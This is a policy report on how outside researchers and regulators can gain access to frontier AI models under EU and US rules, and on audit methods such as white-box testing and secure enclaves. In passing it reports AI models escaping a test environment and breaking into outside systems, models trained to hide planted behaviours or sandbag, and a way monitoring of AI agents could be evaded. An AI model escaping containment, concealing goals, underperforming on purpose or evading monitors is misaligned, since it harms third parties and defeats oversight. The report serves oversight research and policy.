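Labs mostly choose which outsiders to let in, but OpenAI will soon lose part of that choice in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act will also entitle researchers to some of OpenAI's data. The EU's AI Act provides more access to the models themselves, but gives it to regulators. In the United States, the new state laws mainly require labs to publish documents.

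### ChatGPT's designation

OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, three and a half times the DSA threshold of 45 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The figure had already been 120.4 million half a year earlier, well above the threshold. It was harder to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine.

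The Act defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that ChatGPT fits this definition, but noted that no court had yet applied the definition to generative AI. OpenAI could ask a court to rule on the question. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations, and the EU's General Court rejected both cases in 2025.

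ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to reach this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Some other chatbots may come under the Act as part of a larger service. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* contrasted ChatGPT with Grok, which xAI has built into the social network X. Google's AI Overviews are also part of a larger service, a search engine that the Commission designated years ago. Anthropic's Claude is neither designated nor part of a designated service, so researchers can't use Article 40 to get data from Anthropic.

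### The hybrid-service problem

ChatGPT sometimes looks things up online and sometimes answers from what the model learned in training. The Commission therefore called it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". Vermeulen and Lemoine find that the decision does not appear to separate the two functions, so it is unclear how much of the product the new duties cover.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT used its search function for 46% of queries in 2025. On the narrowest reading, the designation covers only those queries, so researchers would not have access to more than half of ChatGPT's use.

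The Commission's designation of Snapchat is a precedent for a narrow reading, because it covers the social network and not private messages. But Snapchat users choose whether to post publicly or message a friend, while ChatGPT users usually don't choose whether it searches. Two people could therefore ask the same medical question and get answers that fall under different rules, without either knowing.

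Lorente and Gardhouse would include all of ChatGPT's users. They argue that a model answering from its training data meets the same need as a search engine, and that its parameters work somewhat like an index. Calling this a search of "all websites" is a stretch, because the model can't draw on pages published after its training ended.

Vermeulen and Lemoine make a more modest argument, which seems stronger. Under Article 34, a company must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", which could include the chat function. The same model writes both kinds of answer and decides when to search, so assessing the search engine properly would be hard without also considering the chat function.

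### What researchers could request from OpenAI

Suppose a team of political scientists wants to study how ChatGPT answers questions about a national election in April 2027. Its safest request would be for data on which websites ChatGPT retrieved, which it cited and how it ranked them. Selecting sources is plainly part of searching, and harm to elections is one of the systemic risks in the Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine also expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT's citations affect the visibility of publishers, so a study of newspapers losing readers would also have a good claim to data.

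The team could also ask for search logs, such as a random sample of election questions that triggered a web search, with the answers and the links people clicked. These logs fall within the search function, but they are far more sensitive than a list of citations because people type their names, illnesses and political opinions into ChatGPT. OpenAI could remove identifying details or let the team analyse the logs in a secure research environment. For some questions, totals would be enough.

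A request for data on safeguards is also promising, because Article 40(4) covers research into whether a company's measures against systemic risk work. If OpenAI instructs ChatGPT to send voters to official websites for polling dates, the team could request the company's tests of that instruction and data on how often ChatGPT failed to follow it.

Ordinary chats are less clearly covered, though the team has a reasonable argument for including some of them. If ChatGPT gives a voter outdated registration rules from memory, part of the mistake was failing to search, and a sample limited to searches would leave out those cases. The argument is weaker for someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about feeling lonely, since a search would add little. Researchers studying mental health would probably need the broader "related systems" reading, and they may have the most to lose if OpenAI or a court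 rejects it.

Researchers mostly can't request data about unreleased models, because a model that only OpenAI's employees use does not create risks through a public service. The one partial exception is that Article 34 requires a company to assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks. After the launch, researchers could ask for the data behind that assessment.

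A request for the model's weights (its parameters) would be weaker still. OpenAI could object that releasing them would endanger its security and trade secrets, even if weights, as numbers in a file, fall under the "access to data" that Article 40(4) provides. The political scientists would also struggle to show that they needed the weights, because the outputs and search records would answer their question.

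The separate right to public data may give researchers little, because most of ChatGPT's content is private. The clearest exceptions are custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users configure and can list publicly. Lorente and Gardhouse think these make ChatGPT partly an online platform, although the Commission designated it only as a search engine. Conversations that users share by link are a less clear case, because anyone with the link can read them but ChatGPT has no public directory of them.

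A bolder researcher could argue that ChatGPT's answers are publicly accessible, since anyone can open an account and ask a question. That would support a right to send thousands of election questions automatically and record the replies. OpenAI could respond that an answer does not exist until someone asks a question, and that the Act gives access to data, not free use of a service. The researcher's argument is worth testing because OpenAI's programming interface may give different answers from the ChatGPT app that voters use.

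OpenAI's data catalogue should give the first evidence of how the company reads its duties. MLex's *VLOPs, search engines must ensure data access for researchers, EU rules say* (2025) lists such a catalogue among the obligations of designated services. A catalogue containing only search data would suggest that OpenAI has chosen the narrow reading. Researchers could still request data missing from the catalogue, but they would first have to argue that the rules cover it.

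Even with a strong application, the data could arrive too late for the election study. If the team applied in the first week of January, the Irish regulator's normal limit of 80 working days would run until late April. Regulators had approved no requests for non-public data from any service by mid-September 2026, so expecting the first ChatGPT data before the vote would be optimistic.

### The AI Act's inspection powers

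The AI Act can give regulators access to the weights and code that researchers probably can't get under the Digital Services Act. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, may evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has requested is not enough. It may also investigate systemic risk, which in this law means large-scale harm from the abilities of the most capable models. A formal alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation.

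Article 92 itself mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) are much more explicit. The Commission can demand:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it;
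- every level of access that the lab gives its own employees, and more if necessary.

The Commission may also set minimum standards for the interface's speed and volume, and the lab must remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. External evaluators often complain of query limits and short deadlines, but they have no comparable right when a lab invites them in.

The Commission may order a lab to switch off logging that would reveal what inspectors are doing. Researchers who use a platform's own secure environment under the Digital Services Act don't get this protection.

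These powers took effect in August 2026. In May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to give access to its Mythos system, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). At that point the Commission could only say that access to Mythos would be "ideal". It can now order access, at least to a model on the EU market, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

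### Outside experts who work for the Commission

Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from its scientific panel. Most members of that panel are academics, so a university researcher could end up examining a frontier model's weights.

But the researcher could not apply to investigate a question of their own. The Commission decides which model to evaluate and why, then looks for people to help. Under Article 40(4), by contrast, a psychologist or political scientist designs the study and asks the regulator to obtain the data. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure, so only the regulator can invoke its powerful rights of access.

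The independence rules are stricter than those for most invited evaluators. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a lab, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could make it awkward to appoint METR or Apollo Research, which gained their experience by working with the labs. An academic with no such contracts would look more independent but may never have tested a frontier model with inside access.

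A lab can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment over that objection only if the lab's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. A lab therefore cannot remove an expert just for being a critic.

Publication is much more restricted. Experts must keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential, and the rules give them no separate right to publish their findings. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can disclose information that a company claims is secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company gets a week to object. The Commission makes the decision, and experts can't force it to release a result.

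### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

The AI Act's Code of Practice comes closer to giving researchers access they can apply for. It is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

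Signatories promise to test a model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators assess its systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside assessment if the model is comparably safe to one that has already proved acceptable, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception could cover a minor update, but a lab might also use it for a model whose new abilities it has underestimated, a mistake an outside evaluator would be well placed to catch.

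After a model is released, Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also commits its developer to giving an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released versions. Evaluators should also get the versions with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning, where it exists. As with the pre-release assessment, the developer can claim an exception for a model that is similarly safe to an accepted one.

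Developers must publish their criteria for assessing applications. This gives a university team a procedure to follow, but the lab still decides whom to admit and how many evaluators are enough. A lab could satisfy the wording by admitting only a few organisations it already knows. Unlike Article 40(4), the Code provides no regulator to approve the team's application, and it gives rejected applicants no way to appeal.

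The protections for those admitted are fairly strong. The developer may not take legal or technical retaliation for their testing or their published findings, which should rule out both lawsuits and blocked accounts. It also may not train its models on their prompts or the resulting answers without permission. In return, evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
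- deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public;
- use their findings to threaten the company or others.

Researchers must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. The company can take longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. The normal limit of about six weeks is a reasonable time to fix many weaknesses, and it is far better than a non-disclosure agreement with no end date.

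But these promises protect "independent external evaluators", and someone who finds a flaw through an ordinary ChatGPT account may not count as one. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* calls for robust safe-harbour provisions in future versions of the code, which are probably most needed by people no lab has invited.

The Code's legal force is also limited. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A lab that withdrew would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but the Act does not require free access for evaluators or forbid retaliation against them. A lab that dropped the Code's commitments on these two points might lose credibility with the Commission without clearly breaking the law.

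### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers to request information about safety, security and training from AI companies. By 26 August it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (The Next Web) reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, so it probably had a heavy workload reviewing the replies.

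OpenAI and Anthropic attracted particular attention because, that summer, unreleased OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered external evaluation, security and the monitoring of how people use models.

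In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not yet demanded access to either company's models in these inquiries.

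An information request depends heavily on the company's own account of what happened, and Anthropic's account of its incidents changed over the summer. The Commission would probably learn more by inspecting the systems and transcripts itself. Even then, outside researchers would have to wait for whatever the Commission chose to publish.

### The research exemption

If OpenAI or Anthropic was only testing an unreleased model, it may be able to answer these inquiries by arguing that the AI Act did not yet apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, notes that the duty to report serious incidents also depends on market access.

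The exemption is sensible because researchers need to test unfinished models, many of which will never leave the laboratory, without completing the paperwork for a commercial product. It is harder to justify when a test model breaks into another organisation's computers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex (2026) that the law would need updating if the exemption covered such cases.

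The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which offers one possible way around it. The OpenAI models did affect real systems, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, designed to gather data. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, since nobody at OpenAI meant to test the models on Hugging Face.

The Commission has suggested another way, telling MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Apollo Research has similarly argued that the Act can cover models a lab deploys only internally. This is persuasive if a lab's staff rely on an unreleased model for their daily work, because the model is then in use and not just being tested, but less so if the model is still undergoing a security evaluation.

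Another part of the Act supports some supervision before release. Developers must tell the European Commission about their most advanced models while still building them, which would make little sense if the Act applied only after release. But this duty doesn't settle whether the Commission can demand a model's weights at that stage. The Commission intends to judge each incident separately, and Lagodinsky complained that this didn't provide enough legal certainty.

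The dispute matters for access because a model may be riskiest before the public can use it. A broad reading of the exemption would let a lab keep an unreleased model from the AI Office for months while its own staff used it, whereas a narrow reading would let the office inspect the model during that time. Neither reading would give independent researchers their own right of access.

### State laws in the US

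California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

A researcher can use these documents to check whether a lab followed its own rules or quietly changed them. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the published claims carry more legal weight than a voluntary blog post. But only California's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A researcher who finds a false statement can report it but can't sue to see the evidence.

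Labs may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The more revealing reports on incidents and internal use go to the state and are exempt from public-records requests.

New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks and release reports. These will help researchers compare labs, but the law doesn't give researchers access to models. Neither state requires labs to hire outside evaluators or licenses the evaluators that labs choose.

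### Federal bills

A federal law could go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Like Article 92, it would give the government access but give other researchers no right to apply for it.

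Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates criticised the proposal as too weak.

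Few organisations can test frontier models well, and a slow licensing system for evaluators could shut out new ones or favour those that already know the regulator. But without licences, a lab can more easily choose an incompetent or friendly evaluator. A licence could set minimum standards of skill and independence, though it would not by itself make a lab give evaluators access or let them publish.

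The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of this provision "not precise enough" and said that it would rewrite it. Depending on the wording, a federal law could displace SB 53 without imposing similar publication duties, which would leave outsiders with less information than they have now.

### Access and publication rights compared

The table covers rules that apply now or from January 2027. The Code of Practice binds only the companies that have signed it.

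| Law or code | Who gets access | To what | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted | Non-public data relevant to systemic risks, including ChatGPT's from January 2027 | Yes; they must publish their results free of charge but keep the data secure |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(12) | Researchers who meet the conditions, including those at non-profits | Data that is publicly accessible on the service | Yes, subject to privacy law |
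| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Potentially weights, source code and everything employees can access | No separate right for experts, who must protect confidential information |
| AI Act Code of Practice, Measure 3.5 | Evaluators whom the developer accepts | Released models, their reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards | Yes; the developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days |
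| California's SB 53 | Everyone | Published safety frameworks and release reports, with redactions | Anyone can analyse and quote them |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Everyone | Much the same documents as in California | Anyone can analyse and quote them |

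## How deep must technical access go, and how can secrets be protected?

Few questions about an AI system require a copy of its parameters. Researchers can answer many with the released product, and many more with a version that lacks safeguards or with records of how people use the product. Deeper access creates larger risks for the owner, so it is harder to refuse researchers who request only the access they need. Owners can also protect much of what they share by controlling where researchers work and what they take away.

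### Which questions need which access

| Research question | Least access likely to answer it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| How does a chatbot answer questions about an election? | Queries to the public product | |
| Could the model help someone make a weapon if its filters failed? | Queries to a version without safeguards | Refusals hide what the model knows |
| Did the lab remove a dangerous ability or only suppress it? | Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples | Ordinary prompts may never bring out a suppressed ability |
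| Does the model have a rare, concealed aim? | White-box access, ideally with the training data | Nobody knows which prompt would trigger it |
| Does the lab's monitoring catch misbehaving AI agents? | Internal documents, staff and the live system | The monitoring is separate from the model |
| How often do teenagers get bad medical advice? | Usage logs, or totals calculated from them | Invented prompts don't show what teenagers ask |

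More access to the model is not always more useful. For example, a researcher with a complete copy of a lab's model still couldn't tell what teenagers ask it.

### Three access levels

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, covering the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing. The middle level gives grey-box access, a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word.

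| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, including to versions without safety training and to copies saved during training; the model's written reasoning; filters can be off | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds full access to internal activity and to the filters, and fine-tuning towards any objective |
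| Information | Broad topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, claims about internal tests, how well safeguards perform | Adds detailed test methods and operating settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or tests that will decide a release |

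Even the lowest level requires more access than the public and some invited evaluators have had. A member of the public can't switch off a chatbot's filters, and some evaluators have had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues think labs could offer Level 2 now. They found no case of an outside evaluator getting white-box access to a closed model.

They read the levels as matching three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define that word. A lab could dispute that reading. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* also recommends shared tiers, so that labs, evaluators and governments mean the same thing by each term.

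More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, a tester who can see a model's word probabilities needs fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But a team with only three days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents.

### How many queries a study needs

Suppose a chatbot does something harmful in a fraction p of conversations. If a researcher sends n independent queries, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

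1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a researcher needs to send about 3/p queries, where p is the probability that the behaviour occurs in any one query. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries therefore takes about 30,000 queries to find. Yet if each of the 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature sent one query, the behaviour would occur almost 16,000 times.

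Suppose the lab allows 1,000 queries a day at 5 cents each. The study takes 30 days and costs $1,500, more than the $1,000 in credits that OpenAI offered per application in 2025. An evaluator with only five days could send 5,000 queries and would have a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour. If each query is a long agent task costing $2, the full study costs $60,000.

Measuring how often the behaviour occurs takes far more queries than seeing it once. To estimate the frequency to within about a fifth, the researcher needs around 96 occurrences, which means 960,000 queries. At the same limit and price, that would take more than two and a half years and cost $48,000. A lab can raise the limit for approved researchers at little risk to its secrets.

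The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. If the behaviour appears only when a user mentions a particular company, and no test prompt does, the researcher could send a billion queries and find nothing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) formalises this limit. No black-box method can reliably estimate the risk in real use unless the expected number of test queries containing the trigger is large. With 30,000 queries and a trigger that appears in one of every 10 million, that number is 0.003.

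### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers can't audit it rigorously, however many prompts they send. They can't try every input, so failing to find a fault doesn't prove that there is none. Their choice of prompts also biases the result, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the fault. If a dangerous request fails, the testers can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. Asking the model to explain its answer is unreliable because the explanation may not match how it reached that answer.

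With white-box access, testers can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues consider a chatbot that might flatter users' political views. If its internal activity contained no information about whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against flattery than any set of sample conversations. However, a capable model's activity probably does contain this information, so the test would rarely give such a clear answer.

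*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because this access lets auditors see how the actual system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since some audits may need more than the minimum.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest later evidence for deeper access in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took a small open model that answered 70% of a set of hazardous biology questions correctly, and tried eight methods of removing this knowledge. After the most successful one, the model scored 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised the score only to 28%, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge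 was gone. However, changing the model itself raised the score to 66%.

Customers who can't fine-tune a closed model might never recover that knowledge either, so the altered model gives a cautious upper estimate of the danger from their use. It gives a direct estimate of the danger from anyone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one.

Other results are less favourable to white-box methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then had ten guesses to identify each behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat. The best black-box tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. None of the white-box tools did as well, and one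 reduced the rate to 22.3%.

This shows that access to internals is of little use without good tools and someone who can interpret the results. Ordinary users may still be unable to do this work, because a chat window doesn't let them give a model raw text without the usual conversation format. Several planted behaviours also appeared in everyday answers, where black-box testing is strongest. The best tool's advantage was much smaller on models trained on example conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

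*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited number of parameters exposed the planted behaviour in all seven models tested from the same benchmark. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that clearly showed the planted behaviour, so the success rate could be lower on harder cases.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training access helped most in detecting models that deliberately underperformed, though it also led to false alarms. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that checking the training data caught a planted behaviour that black-box audits missed.

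Researchers who already have a version of the model without safeguards could sensibly ask for fine-tuning next. Labs can offer it without handing over the parameters, as OpenAI did when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on its servers. Full white-box access is easier to justify when a researcher is looking for something rare or deliberately hidden.

### Secure rooms and on-site work

In a secure research environment, the owner puts the data or model on computers with no open route to the internet. To take away a table or chart, researchers must submit it to a checker, who looks for personal details and trade secrets before releasing it.

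Other fields have for years used physical controls to let outsiders examine confidential material. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices inside the banks they inspect and can read the banks' systems but not alter them, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In American patent cases, outside experts read source code on the opposing party's computers and leave without a copy.

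On-site work also lets evaluators examine things that a lab would struggle to send them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which would then probably escape monitoring. The flaw was hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, and a tester using a remote interface would probably have missed it.

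Working on site doesn't guarantee researchers deep access. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had attacked Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

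Charnock, Williams and colleagues say on-site work requires vetting, managed devices, supervised workspaces and time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. They think many of these are also needed when hiring a new employee. A small evaluator may have to abandon other tests to send even one person for three weeks.

### Sending code to the data

Remote researchers can have a company run their analysis on its data instead of receiving a copy. For example, the psychologist studying dieting videos on a video app gets invented viewing histories from the company, in the same format as the real ones. She writes and debugs her program on these, then submits it. The company's staff check that the program does only what she has described, run it on the real histories and return the totals.

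OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* recommends this as the default for non-public platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose, would add query logs, minimum group sizes and signed records of each run so that others could verify the result. It also warns that a secure system can hold the wrong data or lack the documentation researchers need.

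The method's main weakness is that researchers may not notice errors in records they never see. They could easily miss a gap like the one in Facebook's data on American users. The psychologist should therefore ask for basic checks, such as the number of accounts per country and per month, before she trusts her main result.

### Output checks and differential privacy

The simplest output check is a minimum group size. If the company refuses to release any count based on fewer than ten people, the psychologist can't ask about one named teenager. But she could ask how many of 200 accounts watched videos about eating disorders, then ask the same about 199 of them. Both groups are large enough to pass the check, and subtracting one count from the other reveals whether the person left out watched those videos.

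Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. It guarantees that no result becomes much more or less likely because one particular person is in the data. For any set of possible results,

P(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person)

and the same holds the other way round. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller budget protects people better and requires more noise.

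To release a count of people, the company publishes

true count + noise

where the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. Its standard deviation is √2/ε. With a budget of 1, that is about 1.4, so a true count of 5,000 might come out as 4,999 or 5,002.

Every question uses up some of the budget. If k questions share it equally, each gets ε/k, and the standard deviation of each answer rises to √2 × k/ε. With 1,000 questions and a budget of 1, the standard deviation is about 1,414. That much noise hardly matters for a count of two million users, but it makes a count of 500 useless.

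Researchers can reduce the noise by planning their questions. If the psychologist counts teenagers in separate age bands, each person appears in only one band, so every band can use the full budget. She should also count people instead of videos, because if one teenager could add 500 videos to a total, the noise would have to be 500 times as large. Statisticians can also use a different type of noise and accept a slightly weaker guarantee, with about a one-in-a-million chance of failure. For the same 1,000 questions, this cuts the standard deviation to about 170.

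Differential privacy protects people in a dataset but not a company's trade secrets, because an accurate total can still reveal how often a safeguard fails. Differential privacy also does not help a researcher who needs to read individual conversations, and a secure room is more suitable for that.

### Secure enclaves in practice

When a lab runs an outsider's test, the lab may want to keep its model's parameters secret, and the evaluator may want to keep the test questions secret, because a lab that has seen them could train its next model to answer them. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, keeps data hidden even from the operator of the machine. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running inside the enclave.

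OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried this in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the steps in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*:

1. Each side provided an invented version of its secret asset.
2. A researcher wrote the test on these versions and submitted the code, with rules on who would receive the results.
3. Both sides reviewed the code, checked the enclave's attestation and approved the run.
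4. The enclave received the real assets in encrypted form, ran the approved code and sent the results to the researcher. It then shut down and erased what remained.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, but moving the assets and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants used five rows of biology data and GPT-2, an old public model, in place of real secrets, so the trial provides little evidence of the time and resources needed to test a frontier model. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a lab would normally want to hide.

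A more realistic test followed in 2026, when the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished safety prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Google couldn't see the prompts or answers, and neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Google DeepMind (2026) compares this to keeping exam questions from students until the exam. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the joint technical report, calls it the first live deployment of the method.

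The trial has important limits. AVERI had to put some trust in Google, the company whose model it was testing, because it couldn't inspect some of Google's proprietary code and because Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. MINT Research also notes that nobody published a safety score for Gemini, although AVERI gave Google a confidential report.

Both evaluators still had only black-box access, since they sent prompts and graded the answers. The enclave made their test more secure without letting them look further into the model. In principle, an approved program could read the model's internal activity inside an enclave and release only a summary, but the lab would have to check that the summary didn't leak the model's parameters.

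Computing costs no longer seem to be the main obstacle for small models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran tests in enclaves on ordinary processors, where running the model cost 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip and was 100 times slower. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of using them at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. For the Gemini trial, MINT Research reports an estimate of under 5% and says the main expense is legal agreements and code review.

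The largest models are harder because they run on many chips, while the Gemini trial needed only one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical to run large models entirely inside enclaves because of memory limits and slower performance. It also rejects zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, because they require far too much computing.

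OpenMined has also run pilots with Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Reddit, which exposed more mundane problems, such as how to connect two organisations without opening holes in their firewalls. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations involving sensitive data. Such partnerships may reduce the legal work for later projects if they can reuse the same contracts and approval procedures.

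### Leaks and misuse

These techniques reduce the risk of a leak but can't eliminate it. Evaluators who later join a competitor may pass on ideas they remember, even if they took no files. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators.

Small outputs can also reveal more than they seem to. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a few of a model's parameters would probably be harmless, but sharing the results of certain calculations on the parameters could let someone reconstruct them. A rule that bans exporting parameters would block some safe requests and allow some dangerous ones, so a specialist needs to check unusual outputs.

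*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes enclaves for a government use of AI. Relying on an enclave means trusting the chip's manufacturer, the software built into the chip and the service that checks attestations. It also means trusting the cloud provider to prevent physical tampering. For high-stakes decisions, the paper proposes using chips from more than one vendor.

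Misuse is a separate danger. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses requests could ask it for help with a cyberattack, and so could a thief with the evaluator's password. Temporary accounts and activity logs reduce both risks. On-site work protects better against stolen passwords, because the lab doesn't have to make the model available over the internet.

### Checking that the system is the one in use

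A lab could also show researchers a different system from the one it uses, either to pass a test or for innocent reasons. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider may switch to another version when demand is heavy, or to a cheaper one to save money. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and use the advertised model only for those.

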